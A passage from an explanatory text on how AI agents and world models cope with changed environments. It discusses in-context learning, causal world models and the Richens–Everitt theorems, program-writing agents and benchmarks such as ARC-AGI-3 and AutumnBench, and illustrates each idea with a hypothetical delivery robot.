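Researchers call AdA's kind of adaptation in-context learning, where "context" means the recent history available to the network. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies when in-context learning appears in world models and distinguishes two forms. In *environment recognition*, the network has stored a model of each training environment and uses the history to identify which one applies. In *environment learning*, it builds its predictions from the history itself. The delivery robot is doing environment recognition when it decides between two known polishes, and environment learning when it counts slips on an unknown one.

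They derive an upper limit on the prediction error for each form. After $T$ steps in a new environment, and leaving out the exact constants, the limits are

$$\text{recognition: } \min\!\left(\frac{c\,(N-1)}{\sqrt{T}},\; D\right) + B, \qquad \text{learning: } \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

$N$ is the number of training environments, and $D$ is the largest difference between any two of them. $B$ is the error that remains even with the best-matching stored model. $C$ grows with the number of possible states, actions and observations.

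The important difference is $B$, which doesn't shrink with experience. Suppose the robot knows only the 10% and 30% polishes, and the true slip rate is 20%. The evidence slowly favours 30%, so the robot becomes increasingly certain of a rate that is ten points too high. It takes the carpet, although the tiles would be one move faster. A robot that counts slips gets closer to 20% as it makes more moves.

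Training on more environments makes recognition take longer but doesn't change the time needed for learning. Wang and colleagues infer that networks trained on many simple environments will tend to learn, while those trained on a few complicated ones will tend to recognise. The formulas predict this tendency better than they predict actual errors. For a corridor of 20 squares and two directions, the limit for learning is proven to hold only after about 52,000 moves, at 95% confidence.

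Experiments support the general pattern. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict the motion of a cart balancing a pole, varying gravity, the two masses and the length of the pole. The models had similar amounts of data, drawn from different numbers of environments. A model trained on four environments did well on those four but much worse on new ones, where its largest errors were about the same as those from using the best-matching training environment to make the predictions. A model trained on 8,000 did better on new environments, but only when given more than ten steps of history. The range of conditions mattered as much as the number of environments, since 8,000 from a narrow range worked only about as well as 16 from a wide one.

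They also trained L2World to predict camera images in mazes. Each training set had 320 million frames. The table shows accuracy in new mazes, measured in decibels. An increase of three decibels means the squared error is about half as large.

| Training mazes | Length of each training recording | After 1 step | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10,000 steps | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
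| 32,000 | 100 steps | 18.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 10,000 steps | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 128 | 100 steps | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 19.6 |

The model needed both variety and long recordings. The version trained on both was the worst after one step and the best after 100, and it stopped improving after about 1,000. Specialising still helped in familiar mazes, where the model trained on 128 mazes reached 26.0 decibels and the one trained on 32,000 reached 25.1.

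These mazes don't change while the agent is inside. If one did, part of the history would describe the old layout, like outdated records in a replay buffer. In a related test, Wang and colleagues shuffled 20% or 50% of the past observations. Accuracy fell more for the model trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128, because it relied more on its history. This suggests that the models best at learning new environments could also lose the most accuracy after a change, although shuffled observations aren't the same as outdated ones.

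A fixed network can also represent only a limited range of models, even when its history is informative. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise called CLAW. A second network reads a few seconds of new experience and generates a small correction to the world model's weights. In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, CLAW adapted better than either in-context learning or ordinary retraining. The new environments came from the same known family as the training ones, so CLAW was still prepared in advance for the kind of change it faced.

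### What large pretrained world models have shown

Developers can train a model on enough recorded experience to include a great deal of variety, instead of varying a simulator. Several large world models are trained this way, but succeeding in a new place, succeeding under new rules and producing a realistic-looking demonstration are different achievements.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two labs where its developers had collected no data. The model therefore generalised to new places, but it didn't have to handle new dynamics, because objects fall and slide in those labs as they do everywhere else.

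Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Its world model learned mostly from unlabelled video and needed few recordings labelled with the player's actions. This shows that an agent can learn a lot before it acts, but the recordings came from the same game it played.

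Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates explorable scenes from written descriptions. A demonstration can show that these scenes look plausible, but testing whether the model can make accurate predictions about a particular building after its floor has changed would require comparing those predictions with the building itself.

Alibaba's Qwen Team made comparisons of this kind for software in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a program will return after a command, a click or a search. On the team's own benchmark, where another language model compares each prediction with the real output, their larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 without this training. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. The gain from training is more informative than the lead over GPT-5.4, which means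 little because it is only half a point on the developer's own test.

The most relevant experiment used only command-line data in the final stage of training. Scores rose by 14.2 points on command-line tasks, but also by 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to other tools. The Qwen Team attribute these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But much of the gain appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning how to do the prediction task at all, which would help in every area.

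They also had the model simulate OpenClaw, a platform for software assistants that was absent from its training. An agent that practised in these simulations improved by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks, while practice in simulations by an ordinary language model barely helped. These gains are better evidence than the judge's scores because they depend on whether the simulations were useful. But the simulations started from details of real sessions. In another experiment, which used different tools and gave the simulator no detailed instructions, practice had little or no benefit. No model scored above 38 out of 100 at predicting web search results, partly because the web keeps changing.

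High accuracy figures for language models often come from environments they were trained on. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, two small models predicted the next state of a simulated household with more than 99% accuracy after training on recordings from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples, reached 77%, which is a better indication of how well a model would predict an unfamiliar environment.

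### Changes outside the training range

Even after varied training, the environment can change in a way the training didn't cover. Lee and colleagues tested this by moving the simulated robots' physical settings moderately outside the training range, then far outside it. The table shows average rewards for the same planning method with and without their context encoder.

| Robot and what varies | Context encoder | Training range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
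|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, body mass | No | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| | Yes | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| Running robot, disabled joint | No | 1,847 | 1,917 | 1,228 |
| | Yes | 3,295 | 2,619 | 1,294 |
| Humanoid | No | 1,340 | 759 | 810 |
| | Yes | 1,372 | 904 | 815 |

When the running robot's mass varied, the encoder helped even far outside the training range, although the reward fell by almost half. When a joint was disabled, the encoder lost nearly all of its advantage that far outside the range. It helped the humanoid little in any of the three ranges, but it did help a version with a simpler predictor in all three. Lee and colleagues set the conditions at the start of each episode, so these results also don't show how the agent would respond to a change partway through an episode.

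Kumar and colleagues' real robot handled some conditions outside its training range. It trained with payloads of up to 6 kg but could carry 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. It also walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though it hadn't trained on stairs. A heavier load is the same kind of change as a lighter one, however, and may be easier to handle than a new kind of rule.

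In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested new rules using the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. They pretrained a small network, WARC, on recordings of people playing about two-thirds of the 25 public games, and tested it on the others. They scored its predictions only on the cells that a rule changes, because a model that copied the previous image would get 98.8% of all cells right.

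With its weights fixed, the pretrained network predicted 18.4% of these cells correctly, and a version with a recurrent memory predicted 24.0%. Retraining the pretrained network after every move raised its accuracy to 69.1%. An untrained network updated in the same way reached 35.0%. So in these games, training a new network from scratch worked better than relying on a fixed pretrained one, and adapting the pretrained network worked much better than either.

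In-context learning may still be able to handle new rules, despite the low score for memory alone. WARC's memory version trained on about 17 games, plus altered copies of them, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this may be far too few. But nobody has human recordings of thousands of varied games of this kind, and a company preparing a robot for the real world may have the same difficulty. Even with retraining, half of the rules had to occur about 80 times or more before Onoda and colleagues counted them as reliably learned, and about a fifth never reached that standard.

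*AdaJEPA* likewise cites evidence that even large fixed models can lose much of their performance after small changes.

### Changes that look alike

An agent that infers the conditions from recent experience can't distinguish two conditions that produce the same experience. This is harmless if both call for the same action. For example, different combinations of the 17 physical values can have identical effects on the robot's movement, and the policy only needs enough information to choose an action. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is partly why estimating eight numbers worked better than estimating the 17 values.

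*ε-WM* separates a lasting change in the physics, such as a heavier payload, from a passing disturbance, such as a knock. Both make the robot move differently from what the model predicted, but only the lasting change should affect predictions a minute later. ε-WM therefore adapts on a fast and a slow timescale, without changing its weights. A knock stops affecting RMA within half a second because RMA's history is no longer than that. The delivery robot couldn't use such a short history, since it needs about 19 moves to recognise a polish.

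More time doesn't always help a robot identify what changed. Suppose the delivery robot's slip rate on the tiles rises to 30%, either because of a new polish or because its wheels have worn smooth and now slip on every surface. Both causes produce the same evidence on the tiles, so the robot can't tell which is responsible however long it drives on them. If the cause is the polish, the carpet is faster, taking 26 moves against 28.6 on the tiles. If the cause is the wheels, the carpet takes about 37 moves and the robot should stay on the tiles.

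A robot that trained only on different floors would attribute the slips to polish and take the carpet. A robot that trained equally often on both causes, polish and worn wheels, would expect the carpet to take about 31.6 moves on average, so it would stay on the tiles and never learn which cause was responsible. But nine moves on the carpet would probably reveal the cause, because worn wheels would slip at least once in 96% of such trials. AdA's training rewards this sort of experiment, since the agent can use what it learns in one attempt to do better in the next. The robot then learns what causes the slips as well as how often they happen, and a theorem discussed in the next section connects such causal knowledge with the ability to cope with change.

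## Must an agent that copes with change know what causes what?

Suppose the cleaners mop the tiles one morning in five and always put a warning sign beside the wet floor. The delivery robot's wheels slip on 30% of moves when the tiles are wet and 10% when they are dry. The robot learns to take the carpet whenever it sees the sign, which works well until somebody leaves the sign out permanently. The robot then takes the carpet every day, using 26 moves per delivery, although the tiles would take 23.5 on average.

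The sign reliably indicated a slippery floor as long as the cleaners controlled it. But the sign didn't make the floor slippery, so it stopped being informative once somebody else moved it.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has a variable for each relevant fact, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Here, one arrow runs from the wet floor to the sign and another from the wet floor to the slips. Each variable also has a mechanism, a rule that gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of any combination of facts:

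$$P(\text{wet}, \text{sign}, \text{slip}) = P(\text{wet}) \times P(\text{sign} \mid \text{wet}) \times P(\text{slip} \mid \text{wet}).$$

An intervention is a change to one or more mechanisms from outside. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value, while a soft one changes how the variable depends on its causes. Leaving the sign out all the time is a hard intervention, which statisticians write as do(sign out). It replaces the mechanism for the sign but not the other two, so the tiles are still wet on 20% of mornings, and the average slip rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

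The robot's old records give a slip rate of 30% for mornings with a sign, and more records of the same kind would only confirm that figure. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that accuracy on observed data can't by itself remove a model's errors under intervention.

Records of the floor and the sign alone can't show which one causes the other, because either direction of causation can produce the same probabilities. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues explain in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that finding the direction often requires interventions or data from several environments.

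### Why a small repair might be enough

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the countries, so their temperatures do too, but the effect of altitude on temperature should be nearly the same. A model can therefore move from one country to the other with little correction if it predicts temperature from altitude, but not if it predicts altitude from temperature.

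They generalise this as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a small change in the data usually comes from a change in one or a few causal mechanisms. An agent with a causal model could then repair the affected mechanisms and keep the rest. This assumption could be false in a particular case, but some assumption is necessary. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that learning is impossible if the environment can change in arbitrary ways.

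Suppose the cleaners start mopping on half of all mornings. The table shows how this change affects a model that goes from cause to effect and one that goes from effect to cause.

| Model | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | Wet floor | 20% | 50% |
| | Slip, if wet | 30% | 30% |
| | Slip, if dry | 10% | 10% |
| Effect to cause | Slip | 14% | 20% |
| | Wet floor, if the robot slips | 43% | 75% |
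| | Wet floor, if it doesn't | 16% | 44% |

Both models describe the same facts equally well, but the causal one needs one correction and the reverse one needs three. The gap grows with the number of possible values. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019), the cause and the effect each have $N$ possible values. Probabilities must add up to one, so describing how often each value of the cause occurs takes $N-1$ parameters. Describing the effect takes another $N-1$ for each value of the cause, or $N(N-1)$ in total. If only the frequencies of the cause's values change, the causal model has to relearn $N-1$ parameters (9 when $N=10$), and the reverse model has to relearn up to $N^2-1$ (99 when $N=10$).

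Bengio and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated changes in which each variable could take ten values. The causal model adapted faster, and its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 new examples. With enough data, the two models became equally accurate. The researchers also proposed using the difference in adaptation speed to discover which variable is the cause.

The causal model's advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If the effect starts to respond differently to the cause, the causal model may have to relearn 90 parameters, against 99 for the reverse model. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) adds that counting parameters is an incomplete argument, because standard guarantees for gradient-based training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many of them move.

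They proved that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least $K$ times larger for the reverse model, where $K$ is the number of values. They also studied changes that make the effect independent of the cause, as if the robot got new tyres that grip wet and dry tiles equally well. After such changes, the reverse model sometimes has less distance to move. In one set of simulations with 20 values, it adapted faster in these cases, though the causal model was still faster on average over both kinds of change. In another set, neither model had a consistent advantage when the effect changed.

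A small repair also requires a model with the right variables. Doubling gravity, as Yang did, changes one number in a physicist's equations, but Dreamer has no separate variable for gravity, so the change disrupted its predictions of nearly every movement. Schölkopf and colleagues describe finding causal variables in raw data, such as camera images, as a central unsolved problem. Dividing a neural model by place or by reward, as Alver and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the parts match the causes.

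### Agents that face many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs a causal model to cope with change, if "coping" means acting well immediately after any of a large class of changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

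The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the variables its reward depends on. Choosing a route in the morning qualifies if the robot's wheels don't alter the floor.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single choice is always right.
- The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable without consulting the others. They can fix its value, shift it by a constant or swap its values. The class also includes random mixtures of such interventions, and hiding some observations from the agent.
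- Somebody tells the agent what has changed, and it must act well without retraining.

Telling the agent about the change makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. "Acting well" means that the agent's expected regret is at most $\delta$ after every such change.

If the agent meets this standard, someone who knows the reward function can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct a causal model of every variable that influences the reward. If $\delta$ is zero, the reconstruction gives all the arrows and probabilities exactly. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes only cases where the numbers balance exactly, such as when a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average.

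The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an experimenter wants to learn from the robot's choices how often the floor is wet when somebody else controls the sign. The experimenter hides the sign from the robot and tells it that each morning, with probability $q$, somebody will put the sign out and leave the floor alone, and otherwise somebody will wet the floor.

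The tiles are the better route if the floor is wet on fewer than 59.5% of mornings. The robot therefore takes the carpet when $q$ is near zero and the tiles when $q$ is near one. If $p$ is the unknown chance of a wet floor after somebody puts out the sign, the robot should switch where

$$q\,p + (1-q) = 0.595.$$

If the robot switches at $q = 0.506$, the experimenter can infer that $p$ is 20%. The experimenter then repeats the test with somebody taking the sign away. The robot switches at the same point, from which the experimenter can infer that the sign has no effect on the floor. A robot that acted as if signs made floors wet would take the carpet at every value of $q$ in the original test and lose reward. The full proof repeats this kind of test along every chain of causes that leads to the reward.

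Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any such change. When the model's errors are small, the agent's regret is at most proportional to them.

The condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robot control, because a robot's actions usually change its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove this condition. According to the title of a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), the result holds "even under mediation", which means when decisions do affect the environment.

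### Agents that reach many goals

An agent may also need a world model if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with fixed transition probabilities and a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room and then returning to the charger, or a choice between two sequences.

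The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals with up to $n$ steps. The theorem shows that its choices then determine each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose the delivery robot succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible robot would on goals with up to 101 steps. An observer could then estimate a slip rate of 10% to within 4.5 percentage points. If the goals had up to 1,001 steps, the error would be at most 1.4 points.

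This proof also relies on finding a switch in the agent's behavior. The robot has to try the same move 100 times, returning to the starting square after each attempt. It can succeed either by slipping at most $r$ times or by slipping more than $r$ times, and its actions show which of these it is aiming for. With a slip rate of 10%, a perfect agent switches from aiming for more than $r$ slips to aiming for at most $r$ when $r$ reaches about ten. An observer can therefore estimate the slip rate from the value of $r$ at which the agent switches.

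The bound is loose for rare events. If the probability of falling down the stairs is one in 1,000, the error at 101 steps could be almost five times that probability. A robot could therefore be good at reaching its goals and still have a poor estimate of how likely it is to fall.

Agents whose goals depend only on the next step don't need such a model. A robot can choose between two moves by comparing which is more likely to reach the next square, without estimating either probability. Richens and colleagues proved that it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

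They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but performed well on average. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe.

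Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. If the wet floor and the sign always appear together, the robot can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when somebody moves the sign.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that the agent has a separate world model or plans with one. In principle, an enormous table listing the right choice for every possible change would also satisfy Richens and Everitt's conditions. A critic could reasonably object that such a table contains a causal model only in the sense that a clever observer could extract one. Richens and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they claim only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They reply that every training method must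 learn that information, whatever form it takes.

The theorems also don't show that agents can learn a model efficiently, or at all. They do imply that an agent can't act well after every change unless its training data reveal the causal structure. A robot that has only watched cleaners put out signs isn't guaranteed to decide well after somebody else moves one. Training on many variants of an environment can provide this evidence, but only if the variants include changes to the sign.

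Another objection is that no real agent copes with every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Their result also doesn't cover changes to the reward or the appearance of new variables, such as a lift that opens in the robot's building. The theorem about goals assumes that the dynamics never change, so it gives no guarantee after a new polish.

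The condition that matters most to the choice between adapting and restarting is that the agent must act well immediately. A robot that restarts after every change can eventually do well each time without knowing why the floor changed. Because it doesn't know, it needs extra moves, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

### Accurate routes from an inaccurate map

Good predictions can also hide a poor model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, each network had to produce a legal route one turn at a time. A network trained on shortest routes succeeded 99% of the time.

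The experimenters then forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. With detours at 1% of turns, its success rate fell to 69%. When they instead used the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the success rate fell to 66% with detours at 1% of turns and to 6% with detours at 10%. The streets hadn't changed, so a driver with an accurate map could have found another way every time.

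Another network, trained on random walks through the city, did much better. It succeeded on 97% of rides when random detours occurred at half of all turns, and on 74% when they occurred at three-quarters. Its training routes were worse directions, but they probably included more examples of what could happen after an unusual turn.

These results don't contradict the theorem about agents with many goals. The network trained on shortest routes could reach almost any destination, but reaching one destination is a goal with a single step, for which the theorem gives no useful bound. A closer test would have the network visit a series of places in order.

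*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its network reached the goal on 63.6% of 10,000 rides with detours at three-quarters of turns, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on the rest. The detours always left the goal within reach of the remaining moves, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Many failures came from weak updates to the network's internal record of its position, and when the experimenters edited that record, the network recovered. It seems to have had a usable representation of its position but didn't always keep it up to date.

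Richens and Everitt cite similar evidence from the board game Othello. In a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, a network trained to predict legal moves developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

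In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. They gave the network a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A network that had learned Newton's law should extrapolate to the correct forces. This one predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law.

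The difference would matter if the environment changed. If a star lost half its mass, the old orbits would no longer be a good guide, but Newton's law would still give the new ones. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on such probes performed better after retraining on new tasks that relied on the same underlying model.

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens. The paper's full title gives a guiding role to inductive biases, a network's built-in tendencies to prefer one explanation over another that fits equally well.

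Sometimes the data can't settle the matter. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. A force that weakens with the square of the distance can produce the same orbit as one that grows in proportion to the distance, so observing the orbit can't distinguish the two laws. An experimenter could distinguish them by moving the planet to twice its original distance and releasing it from rest. The pull there would be eight times stronger if the force grows with distance than if it weakens. After about a sixth of the original orbital period, the planet would be at 1.08 times its original distance if the force grows and 1.87 times if it weakens. Observing a planet on an elongated orbit would also help, because its distance from the star varies without intervention.

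## Can an agent build a new model from a few observations?

The delivery robot needed 150 extra moves when it restarted because it discarded its whole model and had to relearn the building. A person who starts work in an unfamiliar building already knows that floors can be slippery, doors can be locked and lifts have buttons, and only has to find out how these things work there. If the robot had the same general knowledge and needed only 15 extra moves, restarting would become better than keeping the old model by the sixth delivery after the change instead of the 59th.

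An agent of this kind would permanently keep its general knowledge and a good way of building models. The models would be small, and the agent could discard them when the situation changed. In 2025, Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed that people reason this way about unfamiliar situations. In their system, a language model reads a description, such as an account of a tug-of-war tournament, and writes a small probabilistic program containing only what seems relevant, such as each player's strength and effort. The system then uses the program to calculate probabilities and answer questions. Its answers were closer to people's judgements than those of language models working alone. However, it worked from written descriptions, so it didn't have to discover any rules by acting.

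### Why a few observations can be enough

Suppose a door in the new building opens only for some settings of 20 on-off switches. There are 1,048,576 possible settings. If any rule is possible, the robot learns nothing about the other settings by trying one, so it has to try them all. If the robot assumes that the rule involves at most three switches, only about 250,000 rules are possible. If each try could eliminate half of the remaining rules, 18 tries would be enough. If the robot also misread the result one time in ten, it would need at least about 34.

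The robot needs fewer observations mainly because of this assumption, which could be false. If the rule involves four switches, it won't be among the robot's candidates, and trying more settings can only show that no candidate fits. An agent that builds models from little data therefore needs a set of possible rules small enough to search but large enough to include the right one.

### Writing the model as a program

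In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues addressed this problem by giving an agent a vocabulary for describing games. Their agent, EMPA ("explore, model, plan agent"), describes a game as a short program that lists the types of object and what happens when they touch. It weighs possible programs by how well they explain what it has seen, tries out unfamiliar objects, and plans by simulating the game. On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people, within minutes of play, while standard neural agents needed far more experience. But the researchers gave EMPA the objects and their positions directly, so it didn't have to find them in an image. They had also designed the vocabulary for games of this kind, and EMPA couldn't propose a rule outside it.

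WorldCoder, mentioned earlier, uses Python instead of a special vocabulary. Hao Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes how it revises its model when the model conflicts with the recorded evidence. An agent of this type works as follows:

1. It tries some actions and records what happens.
2. A language model writes a program to explain the records.
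3. The agent replays the recorded actions through the program and compares each prediction with the recorded result.
4. If they differ, the language model receives the counterexamples and repairs the program.
5. The agent plans with the program and acts until a prediction fails, then returns to step 3.

WorldCoder also requires the program to predict that some plan will earn a reward. This makes the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. If it has never tried a locked door, it may assume that a key will open the door, test that assumption, and repair the program if the door stays shut.

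A program can pass the replay test without capturing any of the environment's rules, for example by listing every recorded move and its result. Such a program can't predict the result of a new move. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) therefore simplifies its program as well as checking it against past observations, on the reasoning that a short program can fit a long record only by capturing some of its regularities.

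A change in the environment complicates the replay test. If a different key starts to open the door after 20 episodes, no fixed rule about keys can reproduce all the records. The agent has to discard the old records or add a condition such as "after episode 20". Adding a condition keeps the old rule in case it applies again, but an agent that explains every surprise this way ends up with a list of exceptions.

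#### Chance, hidden facts and images

The delivery robot would cause the same trouble on an ordinary day. It slips on one move in ten, and a program that predicts a single outcome for each move would get every slip wrong. Replaying 1,000 moves would produce about 100 counterexamples, and a repaired program could fit them only by memorising them.

PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles chance by combining many small programs, each of which gives probabilities for what will happen next. It multiplies them together, with a learned weight $w_i$ for each program:

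$$P(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{w_i}.$$

Suppose one program gives the robot a 90% chance of moving forward, and another, which applies only to wet tiles, gives it 30%. If both have a weight of 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for moving and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for slipping, so the combined chance of moving is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If training raises the second program's weight to 2, the chance falls to 62%. A program whose weight is close to zero has almost no effect, so the system can remove it. This design should suit local changes, since an agent could reweight one small program and leave the others alone.

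PoE-World learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. Like EMPA, it received a list of objects instead of raw images. Finding the objects in an image is a separate problem, and an error in that step can make a correct rule look wrong.

The agent may also have to remember facts it can't currently observe, such as what is in a closed drawer. *PatchWorld* (2026), which uses existing recordings to build programs that model text environments, requires each program to keep an explicit estimate of the parts the agent can't see. One function updates this estimate after an action, another corrects it when new text arrives, and a third predicts the next text. PatchWorld accepts a repair to a program only if it improves predictions on a set of recordings kept for checking. This helps reject repairs that fix one counterexample but break something else.

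A language model can also start with a wrong hypothesis and keep repairing it. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the GIF-MCTS method addresses this by searching over candidate programs, generating new ones as well as improving and repairing old ones. *Memento 3* itself can maintain several world models in parallel.

#### The best results so far

The strongest results from agents that write programs come from the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent in *Executable World Models* started each game with an empty workspace. Using the same method, it solved 8 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. Its average scores, which also depend on how many actions it used, were 41% and 58%, respectively.

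*Tycho* later completed all 25 games with GPT-5.6 Sol and got the maximum score. It took 7,766 actions to finish 183 levels, or about 42 per level. Tycho can repair its program or reason directly without it, because building a model takes work and isn't always worthwhile.

These results don't show that writing a program was necessary. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* points out that the earlier agent combined a program, simplification, replay checks and planning, so it was unclear which of these produced the results. Evidence from a competition run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, is mixed. According to ARC Prize, the winner of the first milestone prize uses a fairly small open model to write and run Python. But the other two prize-winning agents simply choose moves, and the winning team found that adding hand-made tools made its agent worse.

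### People and models in 43 small worlds

Lance Ying and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should test whether an agent can build a new model from a few observations by having it play new games, where it can't rely on a stored model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the three criteria Ying's group set for these games. They should be new in structure, intuitive to people, and varied in both how they work and how players learn about them.

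Warrier and colleagues designed AutumnBench to meet these criteria. It has 43 grid worlds, including simulated plants, sandcastles and a version of the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. A player first explores a world without any goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. It then takes one of three tests, which makes 129 tasks in total:

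- **Prediction.** The player watches a recording with some parts hidden and chooses from six options for the hidden part of the last frame.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes while the player is acting, and the player has to identify when.
- **Planning.** The player has to produce a target pattern in part of the grid, with no resets. The rules are the same as before.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025. The people scored 90.2%, and the best of the five models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested later, reached 39.9%.

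Twenty people attempted each task, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores, rather than the average, to allow for participants who made little effort. On a task with only right and wrong answers, people are counted as succeeding if about five of the 20 do. Each model had a single attempt. If 20 people guessed at random on a prediction task, this method would give them an expected score of about 25%, compared with 17% for one guess. The gap between people and models is too large for the scoring method to explain all of it, but the gap doesn't show how far the models are behind a typical person.

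Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on change detection. An agent acting at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, so some of the planning successes may be weak evidence of the model's understanding. The change-detection scoring is lenient about delay. Under the published formula, a player that reports a change at step 80 when it happened at step 40 still gets 71% of the credit, but a report two or more steps too early gets none. The 19.8% score therefore suggests false alarms or missed changes, since slow detection would have lowered the score much less.

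#### What people did differently

People reset each of the 43 worlds at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of them, though o3 never reset only three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, and the models did this far less. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were running experiments. If a player repeats a sequence of moves from the same starting point but changes one, that change probably caused any difference in the result.

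They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they would need to control the use of resets to show that resetting helped. People also waited more often than the models, but this comparison is less informative because the display advanced by itself when people did nothing.

Limited exploration explains only part of the models' poor results. While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of each world's rules at least once, and the five models triggered between 69% and 83%. The models therefore saw most of the rules in operation but still answered most questions wrongly. In some prediction tasks, they recognised that the recording contradicted a rule they had inferred, then used the rule anyway.

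Warrier and colleagues gave another agent the actual program for each world, and it still did worse than people on all three tests. The agent looked only ten moves ahead when planning and searched for changes with random actions. AutumnBench therefore measures both whether a player's model is correct and how well the player uses it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

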